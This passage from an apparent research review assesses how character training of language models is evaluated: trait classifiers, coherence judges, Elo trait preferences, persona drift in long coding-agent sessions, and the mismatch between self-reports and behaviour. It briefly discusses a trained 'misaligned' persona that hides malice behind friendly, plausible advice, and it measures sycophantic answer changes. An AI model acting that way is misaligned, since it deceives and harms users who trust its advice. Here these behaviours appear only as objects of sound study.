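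A single label also misses side effects. The anonymous draft *Side Effects of Character Training* scored each of Maiya and colleagues' Qwen models against all 11 constitutions. Training on a constitution raised the score for that constitution by an average of 156 points over the untrained model. But on the misaligned constitution, the sarcastic model gained 140 points and the misaligned model only 115. A classifier that labelled all the sarcastic model's replies "sarcastic" would be correct but would not detect its gain on the misaligned constitution.

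It isn't clear that people should be able to recognise the misaligned persona. Under its constitution, the model is meant to hide its malice behind friendly, plausible advice, so a user's failure to notice the malice might be evidence that the training worked. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled replies may pick up patterns that someone reading a single reply would miss. For the sarcastic or loving personas, though, a trait that only a classifier can detect would be of little use to a developer.

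### Exaggeration that counts as success

A Llama model steered to be sarcastic and one trained to be sarcastic were both asked whether vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money. Both replies were recognisably sarcastic, but only the trained model's was usable. The steered model answered in capital letters, then joined dozens of words with hyphens until the sentence made no sense. The trained model made fun of the user's "internet research" and pointed out that doctors usually get paid whether or not people choose to be vaccinated.

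The classifier has no basis for penalising the first reply, because it was trained to label similar steered replies "sarcastic". Exaggeration may even help in the robustness test. If a request to be neutral halves the strength of every persona, a caricature will still be easy to recognise, but a subtle persona may disappear. Yet several constitutions call for subtlety, and the mathematical one includes an instruction not to bring up mathematics excessively.

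Maiya and colleagues therefore tested coherence separately. They used GLM 4.5 Air to choose the more coherent of two replies to the same prompt, taking into account how well each fitted the persona. They kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the replies. The table shows how often the fully trained model won, with standard errors of 2 to 7 points.

| Full training against | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
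|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Distillation only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The trained model's lead over a system prompt on Gemma is within the margin of error. Its other wins are clear, but the percentages may overstate them because they exclude pairs where the judge's verdict changed with the order of the responses. Suppose the verdict changed on 60 of 100 pairs, and the trained model won 36 of the other 40. Its win rate would be 90%, although the judge consistently preferred it in only 36 of the 100 pairs.

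Maiya and colleagues suspect that steering forces the model towards improbable words, but that doesn't explain why, on Llama, the trained model beat the system prompt more often than it beat steering. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the answers that the trained models learned to imitate, so its choices may partly reflect a bias towards text like its own. But models trained only by distillation had imitated those answers too, and they lost to the fully trained models at least three quarters of the time. This bias is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and using a judge from another company could show how much it contributes.

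### Which of two traits a model shows

Maiya and colleagues wanted a broader picture of each character than a choice among 11 labels, so they measured what they call revealed preferences. A system prompt offers the model two traits, such as "blunt" and "gentle", and tells it to pick one and reply in that manner without revealing its choice. The model then answers a real user's message, and GLM 4.5 Air guesses which trait it picked. Maiya and colleagues avoided asking the models to describe themselves because such self-reports are unreliable.

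The traits come from a list of 144. With 25,000 judged replies, each trait takes part in about 350 comparisons, and Maiya and colleagues turn the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, if traits $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected probability that the judge reports $A$ is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 76% of the time. The test was repeated with three wordings, which told the model to pick the trait it would most like to adopt, the one that felt most like itself, or one at random.

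The profiles can separate personas that look similar. Training on either the flourishing or the loving constitution made Llama less arrogant, but the flourishing model leaned more towards ethics and away from sycophancy, while the loving one was gentler and more contemplative. A developer could use such differences to adjust the wording of a constitution.

Maiya and colleagues also found that traits opposed to the persona fell in every case. Because the constitutions describe the desired behaviour, they conclude that the models learned the spirit of each constitution as well as its letter. But Elo ratings are relative, so if some traits rise, others have to fall, and the only finding is which ones fell. Some constitutions also name what to avoid. The loving one rules out harshness and judgement, so a model could score lower on harsh traits by learning only the letter.

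The scores may reflect how the model usually writes rather than which traits it prefers. If the loving model ignores the instruction and writes gently whatever the two traits are, a judge choosing between "patient" and "arrogant" will report "patient", as if the model had chosen it. A developer could distinguish a preference from an inability by telling the model to be arrogant and seeing whether it can. Even without this check, the scores usefully describe how the model tends to write.

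Before training, Qwen was more formal and methodical, Llama more colloquial and Gemma more excitable. The average Spearman correlation between their trait rankings was 0.44, and it rose to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. So, at least for the loving persona, training on the same constitution gave the three models similar characters.

Some of that convergence may come from the procedure rather than the constitution. All three models imitated answers from one teacher, and that teacher then judged them. *Persona cartography charting language model personality* trained a control model on a deliberately neutral constitution, and the model's tendency to apologise when a user wrongly corrected it shifted almost as much as that of a model trained to be agreeable. However, replacing the teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, with DeepSeek-V3.2 made almost no difference to the trained models' behaviour,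 so the choice of teacher may matter little. Training all three models on a neutral constitution and computing the correlation again would show how much of the rise from 0.44 to 0.87 is due to the loving constitution.

### Emails and opposing prompts

If a character is the model's default, it should also appear outside ordinary chat. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* tested this with the released models, the same classifiers and ten of the personas (all except the misaligned one). On ordinary chat replies, the average F1 was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on the base model. The models then used software tools to complete tasks that ended with sending an email. On those emails, the F1 was only 0.29 to 0.55, where guessing would give about 0.09. Models trained with distillation alone scored 0.18 to 0.26, so introspection helped here as well.

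In a follow-up, the models drafted an email without the tools or the long instructions that came with them. Most of the drop went away, so it seems to come more from working as an agent than from writing an email. But the classifiers were trained only on chat replies, so they may miss a persona in an email that a human reader would notice. Until people label some of these emails, we can't tell whether the drop is a loss of character, a classifier failure, or both.

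Prompts that ask for a different persona are also a harder test than requests for a neutral one. *Side Effects of Character Training* tested three trained Qwen models (loving, sarcastic and misaligned) with system prompts for each of the same three personas. Training accounted for 95% of the variation in how loving the replies were, but only 43% of the variation in how misaligned they were, and a loving prompt removed most of the misaligned model's malice. An average over 11 personas hides differences like this one, which may arise because Qwen was originally trained to be helpful and harmless. That training fits a loving persona but works against a misaligned one.

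The draft's scores come from EigenBench, a method in which models judge one another's replies against a constitution. *EigenBench* (2025) had already used it to confirm that training on the loving constitution worked on Llama. This is useful support because it doesn't depend on GLM 4.5 Air or the ModernBERT classifier, but the judges are still language models.

### No human raters

Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models to score trait choices and coherence "may introduce bias and circularity", and say that human raters and other judges would strengthen the findings. They don't give the same warning about the ModernBERT classifier, although no human ratings support it either. Lambert is more direct, writing that the classifier method "needs more investment" but was the best available when nobody had published evaluations of character training. In mid 2026, Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement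 Learning from Human Feedback*, still listed how to study character training among the open questions. *A list of research directions in character training* describes Maiya and colleagues' evaluations as a good starting point and suggests adding automated audits, in which a model generates hostile conversations with many turns.

A developer with one persona could fill the most obvious gap with fairly little effort, using the same kind of blind paired comparison that can test for a small change in warmth. Raters would compare a reply the trained model gave after a request to drop the persona with a reply from the untrained model, and pick the more sarcastic one. With 100 pairs, the share of picks going to the trained model would have a margin of error of at most about 10 points. Repeating the comparison without the request would show how much of the sarcasm remained after it.

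## Measuring drift in long coding sessions

A chatbot may also lose its character simply because the conversation runs long. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported an early example in 2024, using chatbots that talked to copies of themselves. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that the older model LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of this self-chat.

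In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) object that such tests mix the effect of conversation length with the effect two models have on each other. Ko and Geiping's own results support the objection. When two copies of a model debated for 20 turns, their replies moved towards a region of embedding space typical of that model, whatever the topic. A persona could therefore fade in self-chat because each copy reinforces the other's habits, which a human user would not do.

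### Questions put to a copy of the session

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for drift in real work, using 57 sessions donated by 29 people who had used Claude Code or Codex CLI. In these programs, a language model edits files and runs commands for a user. Each session contained between 28 and 2,484 user messages. When a session gets too long, the programs replace the older part with a summary. This step, called compaction, happened 169 times in the 57 sessions.

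Asking the model about its character during a session would affect the rest of the session. Ding and colleagues therefore copied the session at a chosen point, told the model in the copy to set the coding aside, asked one question, and discarded the copy. They wrote 25 questions, including "Who are you?" and "Are we friends?", but their main analysis uses only the five about coding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each reply, seeing only the question and the reply, not the session. It gave 3 to a reply that disclaimed personal preferences or experiences, as a cautious assistant would, and 0 to a first-person claim with no hedging.

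A long context can change a model's replies whatever it contains. As a control, Ding and colleagues asked the same questions after meaningless filler text, with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns as the real session. The drift gap is the average difference between the two scores:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\left(\bar{J}_p^{\text{filler}} - \bar{J}_p^{\text{session}}\right)$$

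Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of questions and $\bar{J}_p$ is the average score on question $p$. A positive gap means the model sounded less like a cautious assistant after the real session.

One of the five coding questions is "What's your favorite programming language and why?" At a late point in one session, after the filler, the model disclaimed any preference and scored 3, but after the real session it chose Python and scored 0, a gap of 3. If the other four questions had shown no difference, $\Delta$ would be 3/5 = 0.6, twice Ding and colleagues' threshold of 0.30.

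The real session can also change what a truthful answer would be. Another of the five questions is "Have you ever debugged a really frustrating problem?" A model can reasonably say yes after hours of debugging, but it has nothing to mention if it has read only filler. In one test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, this question had a gap of 3.0, the largest possible, and accounted for half of the total gap across the five questions. So some of the measured drift may be the model correctly using its context.

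### Seventeen models out of 23

To compare models, Ding and colleagues took one representative Claude Code session with 1,242 user messages and 9,643 steps (messages from either side), and questioned 23 models at up to 12 points in it. Seventeen models had a gap of at least 0.30, but the count would be 20 with a threshold of 0.25 and 13 with a threshold of 0.40. The gaps were smaller for 22 of the 23 models when the calculation included all 25 questions.

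The table shows five of the models, with scores averaged over the five coding questions and 12 points.

| Model | After filler | After the session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

The gap does not measure where a model ended up. GPT-4o counts as one of the 17 drifting models and Opus 4.1 does not, but after the session GPT-4o was still much closer to the cautious assistant in the rubric. Opus 4.1 expressed preferences freely even after filler. Its score therefore had less room to fall, although Qwen 3 Next's score fell from a similar starting point. Ding and colleagues call the Opus result the most pressing open question in their data. The rubric may describe a manner that Opus 4.1 never had by default,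 in which case a low score would not show that it lost its character.

The comparison also rests on a single session produced by Claude. The other companies' models read a transcript of Claude's work, so their gaps may show how readily they pick up another model's manner. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how the 23 models drift in their own sessions. They tested only Sonnet 4.5 on two more sessions and found gaps of 0.37 and 0.62, compared with 0.63 in the first.

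They then ran the five questions on all 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, whose average gap was only 0.17. Newer models differed widely on smaller sets of sessions. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest in the study, and GPT-6 had a gap of 0.01.

### An early shift

The word "drift" suggests a change that builds up as a conversation grows. To find out when the change begins, Ding and colleagues questioned four Claude models at eight points in the first 1,500 steps of the representative session. The table gives the gap at six of those points. For the first three models, most 95% intervals are about ±0.4.

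| Step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Sonnet 4.5 had shifted after one message, and the other two models that shifted had done so by step 25. Any later growth in the shift is within the margin of error. Across the 57 sessions, Sonnet 5's gap was 0.04 larger in the first third of a session than in the last third.

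These tests could have missed a slow change because they gave the model only about 30,000 characters of context, which is a small part of what has happened by late in a session with thousands of steps. Ding and colleagues repeated the test with the whole context and found an average change of 0.01 from the beginning of a session to the end. But the 95% interval runs from −0.17 to 0.18, so this check could have missed a change large enough to double Sonnet 5's whole gap of about 0.17.

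Ding and colleagues found stronger evidence against a gradual process when they shuffled the real session or replaced it with an unrelated one. The scores were within 0.02 of those after the original session, a difference that chance could explain. If the order of events and the user's own history make no detectable difference, the model's character isn't slowly eroding over a particular conversation. Having real work in the context seems to be enough to change the scores.

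In the 57-session study, the gap was 0.20 when the reference was meaningless filler and 0.68 when it was a chat with no earlier context. The filler alone must therefore have lowered the score by about 0.48, more than twice the further drop caused by the real content. A length-matched control is the right choice for isolating the effect of content, but a user who compares a long session with a new chat would notice the whole 0.68, not just the headline gap of 0.20.

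The shift is also easy to reverse. Ding and colleagues inserted a short reminder that the model is an AI with no aesthetic preferences, followed by an example of a terse reply. On ten sessions, this raised Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91. This increase is unsurprising because the reminder supplies an answer that scores well on the rubric. But a similar exchange about converting kilometres to metres also raised the score, to 2.00. If a few messages on an unrelated subject can undo part of the shift, the model's manner probably depends heavily on what it has read most recently.

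Compaction removes much of the old conversation, but it did not clearly reduce the gap. Over the 169 compactions, the average gap fell by 0.03, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.074 to a rise of 0.019. This rules out a complete reset but not a partial one, since a fall of 0.074 would be almost half of Sonnet 5's gap. Compaction could also have restored the old manner too briefly for the questions to detect. In the representative session, they came about 100 steps after each compaction, and the table shows that a model can shift within 25 steps.

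So the evidence for gradual drift in these sessions is weak, but the evidence for an early shift is fairly good, at least for some models. If the shift is complete by step 25, limiting the length of sessions would achieve little, and a test with a few dozen steps of real work would find most of the shift in far fewer steps than a full session.

### A second judge, phrase counts and bash commands

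All these gaps depend on Sonnet 4.6's scores. Ding and colleagues had GPT-5 rescore 190 replies from 19 models. The two judges gave the same score 61.1% of the time and were within one point of each other 93.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.42 and Spearman's correlation was 0.75. The judges therefore ranked the replies similarly but often disagreed on the exact score. The 93.7% is less impressive than it sounds, because two judges choosing among the four scores at random would be within one point 62.5% of the time.

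Both judges found an average gap of 0.32 on these replies. For single models, the check had only five replies in each condition, and the results were erratic. Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.80 according to Sonnet and −0.20 according to GPT-5. With 125 replies in each condition, the figures were 0.90 and 0.82. Both judges gave DeepSeek V3 a gap of −1.00 in the small sample, but 0.44 and 0.54 in a larger one. They had agreed about replies that were unrepresentative, a sampling problem that adding a second judge can't correct.

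The judges agreed less on the 57 sessions. Sonnet 5's average gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges, with a mean of 0.04, and the main judge, Sonnet 4.6, gave the highest. Whether Sonnet 5 appears to have shifted at all therefore depends on the judge. But all five judges gave Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 larger gaps than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, so the scores seem more useful for comparing models than for measuring how much any one of them shifted.

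To avoid relying on judges, Ding and colleagues also computed six features directly from the text:

- hedging phrases per 100 characters, such as "as an AI"
- expressive phrases per 100 characters, such as "I love"
- whether the reply commits to something on a fixed list, such as Python or chess
- the number of em dashes
- the number of paragraph breaks
- the logarithm of the reply's length

They used principal component analysis to combine the features and find the direction along which the replies differed most. That direction accounted for 35% of the variation, and the judge more often scored replies at one end of it as drifted.

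Anyone can recompute these features and get the same numbers, so the result can't be an arbitrary choice by the judge. But the first three features are not fully independent of the rubric, because both treat hedging as the mark of an assistant. If that definition is wrong, the rubric and the phrase counts will be wrong in the same way. Fixed lists also miss things that a reader would catch. For example, one reply that scored 0 begins "Python — for the same reason it dominates ML research". The commitment feature requires both a name and a listed expressive phrase, so it would be zero for this reply unless such a phrase came later.

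The third check tests whether the model follows a format. The model is told to output one bash command (a terminal command) with no introduction or markdown, and a short program checks whether the reply complies. The table compares the results for the four Claude models with their judged gaps. The length column gives the range of medians over three sessions.

| Model | Judged gap | Drop in compliance, percentage points | Length relative to filler |
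|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.83 | 52.9 | 1.5–2.8 times |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 20.3 | 6.8–8.7 times |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.63 | 37.9 | 5.5–8.1 times |
| Opus 4.1 | −0.05 | 17.5 | 7.1–10.1 times |

Real sessions clearly changed how these models replied, and the change was visible even without a judge. But the format test and the judge seem to measure different things. Opus 4.1 had no judged gap, yet it complied less often and its replies lengthened the most. Haiku 4.5 had the largest judged gap, but its replies lengthened the least.

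The extra length isn't clearly a change in manner either. When replies passed the test after both the real session and filler, those after the real session were still 4.5 to 7.3 times as long on average. A passing reply is a single line with no introduction, so the model was probably writing a more elaborate command, perhaps one suited to the project. When the instruction fixed the exact output, such as a one-word answer or a given piece of JSON, Sonnet 4.6's replies after the real session were no longer than those after filler.

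The three checks show that real coding sessions change the text of many models' replies, often with less hedging, but not that a user would see a different character. Ding and colleagues report no human ratings of the replies, so nobody has checked whether people consider "Python" a worse answer from a programming assistant than a disclaimer. Some users may prefer it. Asking people which of two replies sounds more like the assistant they started with would test the rubric.

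### Other reference points for drift

ContextEcho compares a model's reply with what the same model writes after filler. Other studies use different points of comparison. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures how close a model's internal activations are to those of its default assistant. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) compares a simulated speaker's answers with the ones it gave before the conversation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues have a judge compare replies with a description of a fictional character.

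| Study | Reference | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | the same model after filler | none of the replies |
| Lu and colleagues | the model's default activations | harmfulness labels, not the drift measure |
| Luo and Laban | the speaker's first answer | role confusion, not the drift measure |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | a character description | 50 of the judge's ratings, by one person |

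To build their measure, Lu and colleagues had three open models play up to 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. They also recorded the activations when the model answered as itself. Subtracting the average of the roles from this default gives a direction that they call the Assistant Axis:

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

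Projecting a reply's activations onto $a$ shows how assistant-like the model's internal state is. Unlike ContextEcho, this needs no extra question or judge for each reply, but it needs access to the model's internals.

In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed in the assistant range when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed their emotional problems or asked about the model's own nature. This need not contradict ContextEcho, which interrupted the coding work with a personal question and didn't score the coding replies. Lu and colleagues also found that the user's latest message predicted a reply's position well, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation, but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model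 was before. A downward curve over 15 turns may therefore mainly reflect users asking increasingly personal questions.

When Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end of the axis, its projection recovered but the judge's score fell slightly. This is a weak test because they tried only four steering strengths at one layer, but it is a reason not to treat the projection as a substitute for reading the replies. The axis would also mislead a developer whose chatbot is meant to be sarcastic. In Llama 3.3 70B, sarcasm is one of the traits least like the default assistant, so a high projection could mean that the chatbot had lost its persona.

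Luo and Laban's measure works with any persona. Before a conversation begins, they ask the simulated speaker about its values, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. They repeat the questions during the conversation, in a separate call so that the answers don't affect what follows, and convert each answer into an embedding. With $A_0$ as the first answer, $A_t$ as the answer at turn $t$ and $E$ as the embedding model, the drift is

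$$D_t = 1 - \cos\left(E(A_0), E(A_t)\right)$$

A score of 0 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. The method assumes that paraphrases have nearly the same embedding and that the right answer stays the same. The second assumption is doubtful for a question like "What motivates you at this stage of your life?", since someone who has just talked through a career problem might reasonably answer it differently. The first answer may also be out of character, in which case a perfectly stable speaker would repeat the mistake.

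Luo and Laban used the score to test a conversation history format that marks each message as the speaker's own or its partner's. With GPT-4o mini as both speakers, the new format lowered average drift by 0.024 to 0.042, depending on the question. Those numbers are hard to interpret on their own, but human annotators had also looked for a related failure called echoing, in which a speaker takes over its partner's role. They found it in 82% of a sample of conversations with the ordinary format and in none with the new one. The new format therefore eliminated echoing in the sample but changed the embedding distance only slightly. Perhaps a speaker that had stopped acting on its persona could still describe it when asked.

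The annotators also found that Luo and Laban's echoing judge was less reliable with the new history. On the sample with the ordinary history, 97% of the conversations it flagged were real cases of echoing. With the new history, it still flagged between 3% and 24% of conversations, depending on the models, all of them false alarms. A developer relying on the judge would have concluded that echoing had become rarer, not that it had disappeared.

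Luz de Araujo and colleagues provide the best evidence here for a decline that continues over a conversation. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, for more than 100 rounds. The user's messages came from a fixed list, which avoids the problem with self-chat. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for practical help, such as recipes or travel plans. A judge rated each reply from 1 to 5 for the character's knowledge, style and staying in the role.

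All three ratings fell as the conversations went on, and they fell further when the user wanted practical help. The replies also became more like those of the same model without a persona. Software that detects word combinations distinguishing replies with the persona from those without it found 41% fewer at the end than at the start, which supports the decline without relying on the judge. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the persona description. That explanation would fit a persona that exists only in the system prompt, whereas ContextEcho tested models' default manner.

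To check the judge, one of the researchers rated 50 replies from the conversations. The researcher and the judge gave the same rating 64% of the time and were within one point of each other 94% of the time. With only 50 replies, the true rate of exact agreement could be from about 50% to 76%. The 94% is strong evidence only if the ratings covered the whole scale. If nearly all of them were 4 or 5, even random ratings would be within one point. The paper's overall kappa of 0.65 doesn't show how well the judge rates these conversations, because it pools several tasks, from spotting refusals (0.96) to choosing the better answer to a general instruction (0.12). Agreement on the 50 replies is also pooled across all rounds, so part of the decline could still come from judge errors that change with the turn number.

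## Using the chatbot's description of itself as the standard

Luo and Laban's drift score compares a simulated speaker's answers with its earlier ones, so it needs no written description of the right character. But it only checks self-descriptions against each other. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares a self-description with behaviour.

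User simulators are language models that play the part of a user so that developers can test a chatbot without recruiting people. Developers can build a simulator's persona from a real chat log. If the log shows someone asking for help with a spreadsheet, nobody knows how assertive or imaginative that person is, so developers can't check the simulator's personality against the real user's.

### One questionnaire and two tests of behaviour

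Zhang and colleagues score each persona on six facets of personality, which they took from a standard questionnaire with 15 because they expected them to show up in ordinary chat. The model plays the persona throughout and produces three profiles, each with a score from 1 to 5 on every facet:

1. For the self-report, the model says how far it agrees with 18 statements about itself, three per facet. It does this five times with the statements in a different order, and the median counts.
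2. In the scenarios, it chooses what to do in 30 everyday situations, five per facet. Every option has a score fixed in advance, so this part needs no judge.
3. In the open replies, it answers 18 questions about its behaviour in its own words. A judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores each answer three times against a rubric.

The consistency score is Pearson's correlation between the self-report and one of the two behavioural profiles. Here is an invented persona:

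| Facet | Self-report | Scenarios | Open replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Respectfulness | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Productiveness | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Emotional volatility | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Intellectual curiosity | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Creative imagination | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The self-report differs from its own mean by 2, −1, 1, −1, 1 and −2, and the scenario scores differ from theirs by 1, 0, 1, −1, 0 and −1. Multiplying these pairs and adding them up gives 6, and the two sets of squares add up to 12 and 4, so

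$$r = \frac{6}{\sqrt{12 \times 4}} \approx 0.87$$

The open replies score exactly one point lower than the scenarios on every facet, but Pearson's correlation ignores a constant offset, so theirs is also 0.87. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report Lin's concordance coefficient, which penalises differences in level and spread:

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2 s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar x - \bar y)^2}$$

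Here $s_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two profiles, and $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are their variances. In the example, the concordance coefficient is 0.75 for the scenarios and 0.55 for the open replies. The choice of coefficient can matter a great deal. For open replies from personas built on one collection of chat logs, the rankings of construction methods by concordance and by Pearson's correlation were unrelated.

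A high correlation may also have little to do with the particular persona. If most simulated users come out as respectful, curious and calm, almost any self-report will fit almost any behaviour. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing each persona's behaviour with the self-reports of all 75 personas in one dataset. The persona's own self-report was the best match 15% of the time for scenarios and 10% for open replies, compared with 1.3% by chance, so the score does pick up something specific to the persona. But on average, about ten of the other self-reports fitted the scenario choices better than the persona's own.

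### Personas that people have voted on

Those 75 personas are fictional characters and public figures from the Personality Database, a website where users vote on their personalities. The votes provide an outside standard, so Zhang and colleagues could check whether the self-report leads to the same conclusions. They described each persona to four models in five ways. The table gives the average correlation between behaviour and each standard. The last column averages the published figures for the four models.

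| What the model received | Agreement with self-report | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|---|
| Name and a list of traits | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Name only | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Encyclopedia passages, name removed | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Summary of quotations, name removed | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| The quotations themselves, name removed | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The five methods rank in the same order under both standards, apart from a tie in the middle. A developer using the score without the votes would have chosen the same best method and avoided the same worst one, as Zhang and colleagues intended.

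The matching order is weaker support than it looks. The list of traits in the first row came from the votes, so that method was almost certain to come first by either standard. The other methods differ greatly in how plainly they describe the persona to the model, and a plainer description probably makes all of a model's answers more alike, whether or not they are right. The self-report was also least helpful where the choice was close. With GLM-5.1, the encyclopedia passages clearly beat the summary of quotations when judged by the votes (0.65 to 0.53), but the two scored almost the same when judged by the self-report (0.79 and 0.80).

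The order also does not show that a consistent persona is an accurate one. Across individual personas, agreement with the self-report and agreement with the votes correlated at 0.29 to 0.44. The correlation fell to 0.22 when one figure came from scenarios, the other came from open replies, and the two methods that gave the name were left out. At 0.22, consistency accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. A developer might use the score to choose a method of building personas, but it is little help in deciding which individual personas to trust.

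The personas in the last two rows of the table are the most similar to one built from a stranger's chat log. For those personas, the self-reports correlated with the votes at only about 0.30, computed facet by facet across personas. On the same kind of calculation, the scenario choices correlated with the self-reports at 0.68 to 0.81. The models' choices were therefore largely consistent with their self-reports, but both often differed from the voters' view of the persona. Some of that difference comes from the votes, which are noisy and cover only five broad traits.

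Real chat logs include no votes to check scores against. Replacing the log with a profile that GPT-5.5 extracted from it raised Hy3-preview's consistency from 0.74 to as much as 0.88 but barely changed GLM-5.1's. Zhang and colleagues give two possible reasons for such gains. The profile may make scattered information easier to use, or it may be easier to follow because it leaves out what was individual about the user. A profile that described every user as "polite and hard-working" would probably score very well.

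### Steady self-reports, fading behaviour

Zhang and colleagues measured each persona once. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, followed self-reports and behaviour through a conversation. They told seven models to play an adult with high, moderate or low levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and gave them no persona in a fourth condition. Each model talked about its working day for 18 turns with a neutral partner that only asked simple questions. At turns 6, 12 and 18 the model filled in a clinical questionnaire about itself, scored from 0 to 36. Three other language-model raters, which had not seen the persona instructions, filled in the observer's version from the conversation so far. (Three of the seven models also served as raters.)

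| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| None | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Self-reports hardly changed over 1,370 conversations, while observers' ratings of the high persona fell by a fifth. The ratings fell 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who checked the persona by asking the model about itself would have missed this decline. A correlation across several traits could also fail to show it, because the correlation stays the same if all the traits fade in proportion.

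The bottom row shows an equally serious problem with self-reports. Models with no persona gave themselves about 15 points, almost as many as models playing a moderate case, although observers saw almost no symptoms in the first group and many in the second.

The self-reports were steady because the persona description was still in the prompt when the model filled in the questionnaire, so it could answer largely from its instructions. The observers had to infer the persona from what the model wrote, a difference that Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge.

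The decline in the observers' ratings is harder to interpret. Five psychologists rated 20 accounts of a working day, and their average ratings agreed very closely with the models' (0.95, where 1 is perfect). But these were single accounts from a separate experiment, and they ranged from no symptoms to severe ones, which makes agreement easy. No person rated the later turns of a conversation. The talk may also have moved to subjects where symptoms seldom show, or the raters may treat long texts differently. On the other hand, each rating covered the whole conversation so far. If the raters in effect averaged over it, the last six turns of the high persona would have scored about 11, and the real fall would be nearer 6 points than 3.5. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found a similar fading in conversations of more than 100 rounds.

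### Saying one thing and doing another

The main objection to using a model's self-report as the standard is that it may have little to do with how the model acts. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models. (This is a different team from the Han and colleagues who imitated television characters.) The researchers prompted the models to be agreeable, then measured how agreeable the models said they were and how sycophantically they acted. To measure sycophancy, they gave each model a moral dilemma, then presented it again with a user's opposing opinion. A model counted as sycophantic if it changed its answer.

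Han and colleagues then tested how well each measure predicted whether a model had been given the agreeable prompt. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that it had been by at least 36. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by between 0.95 and 1.4, depending on the prompt's wording. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the self-report analysis included five other traits, but the gap is far too large to be explained by that difference. Similarly, a persona with strong self-control changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on risk-taking in a card game.

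It is less clear that the models failed to act agreeably. A kind person can still keep their opinion on a moral dilemma, and even in people, broad traits predict particular choices poorly. The relevant behaviour for a chatbot's style is its writing, which persona prompts clearly change. In the single accounts that Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues collected, observers gave an average of 2 points with no persona and 20 with the high persona. The evidence from Han and colleagues is therefore stronger for decisions than for tone.

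In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), including much of the same team, used questionnaires that better matched the tasks. They asked 11 models what they intended to do in each task, such as whether they would turn over cards carefully in a card game. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the answers predicted behaviour with an average correlation of 0.40 over three tasks, about as well as people's intentions predict their own behaviour. Broad personality traits predicted almost nothing about how the models behaved.

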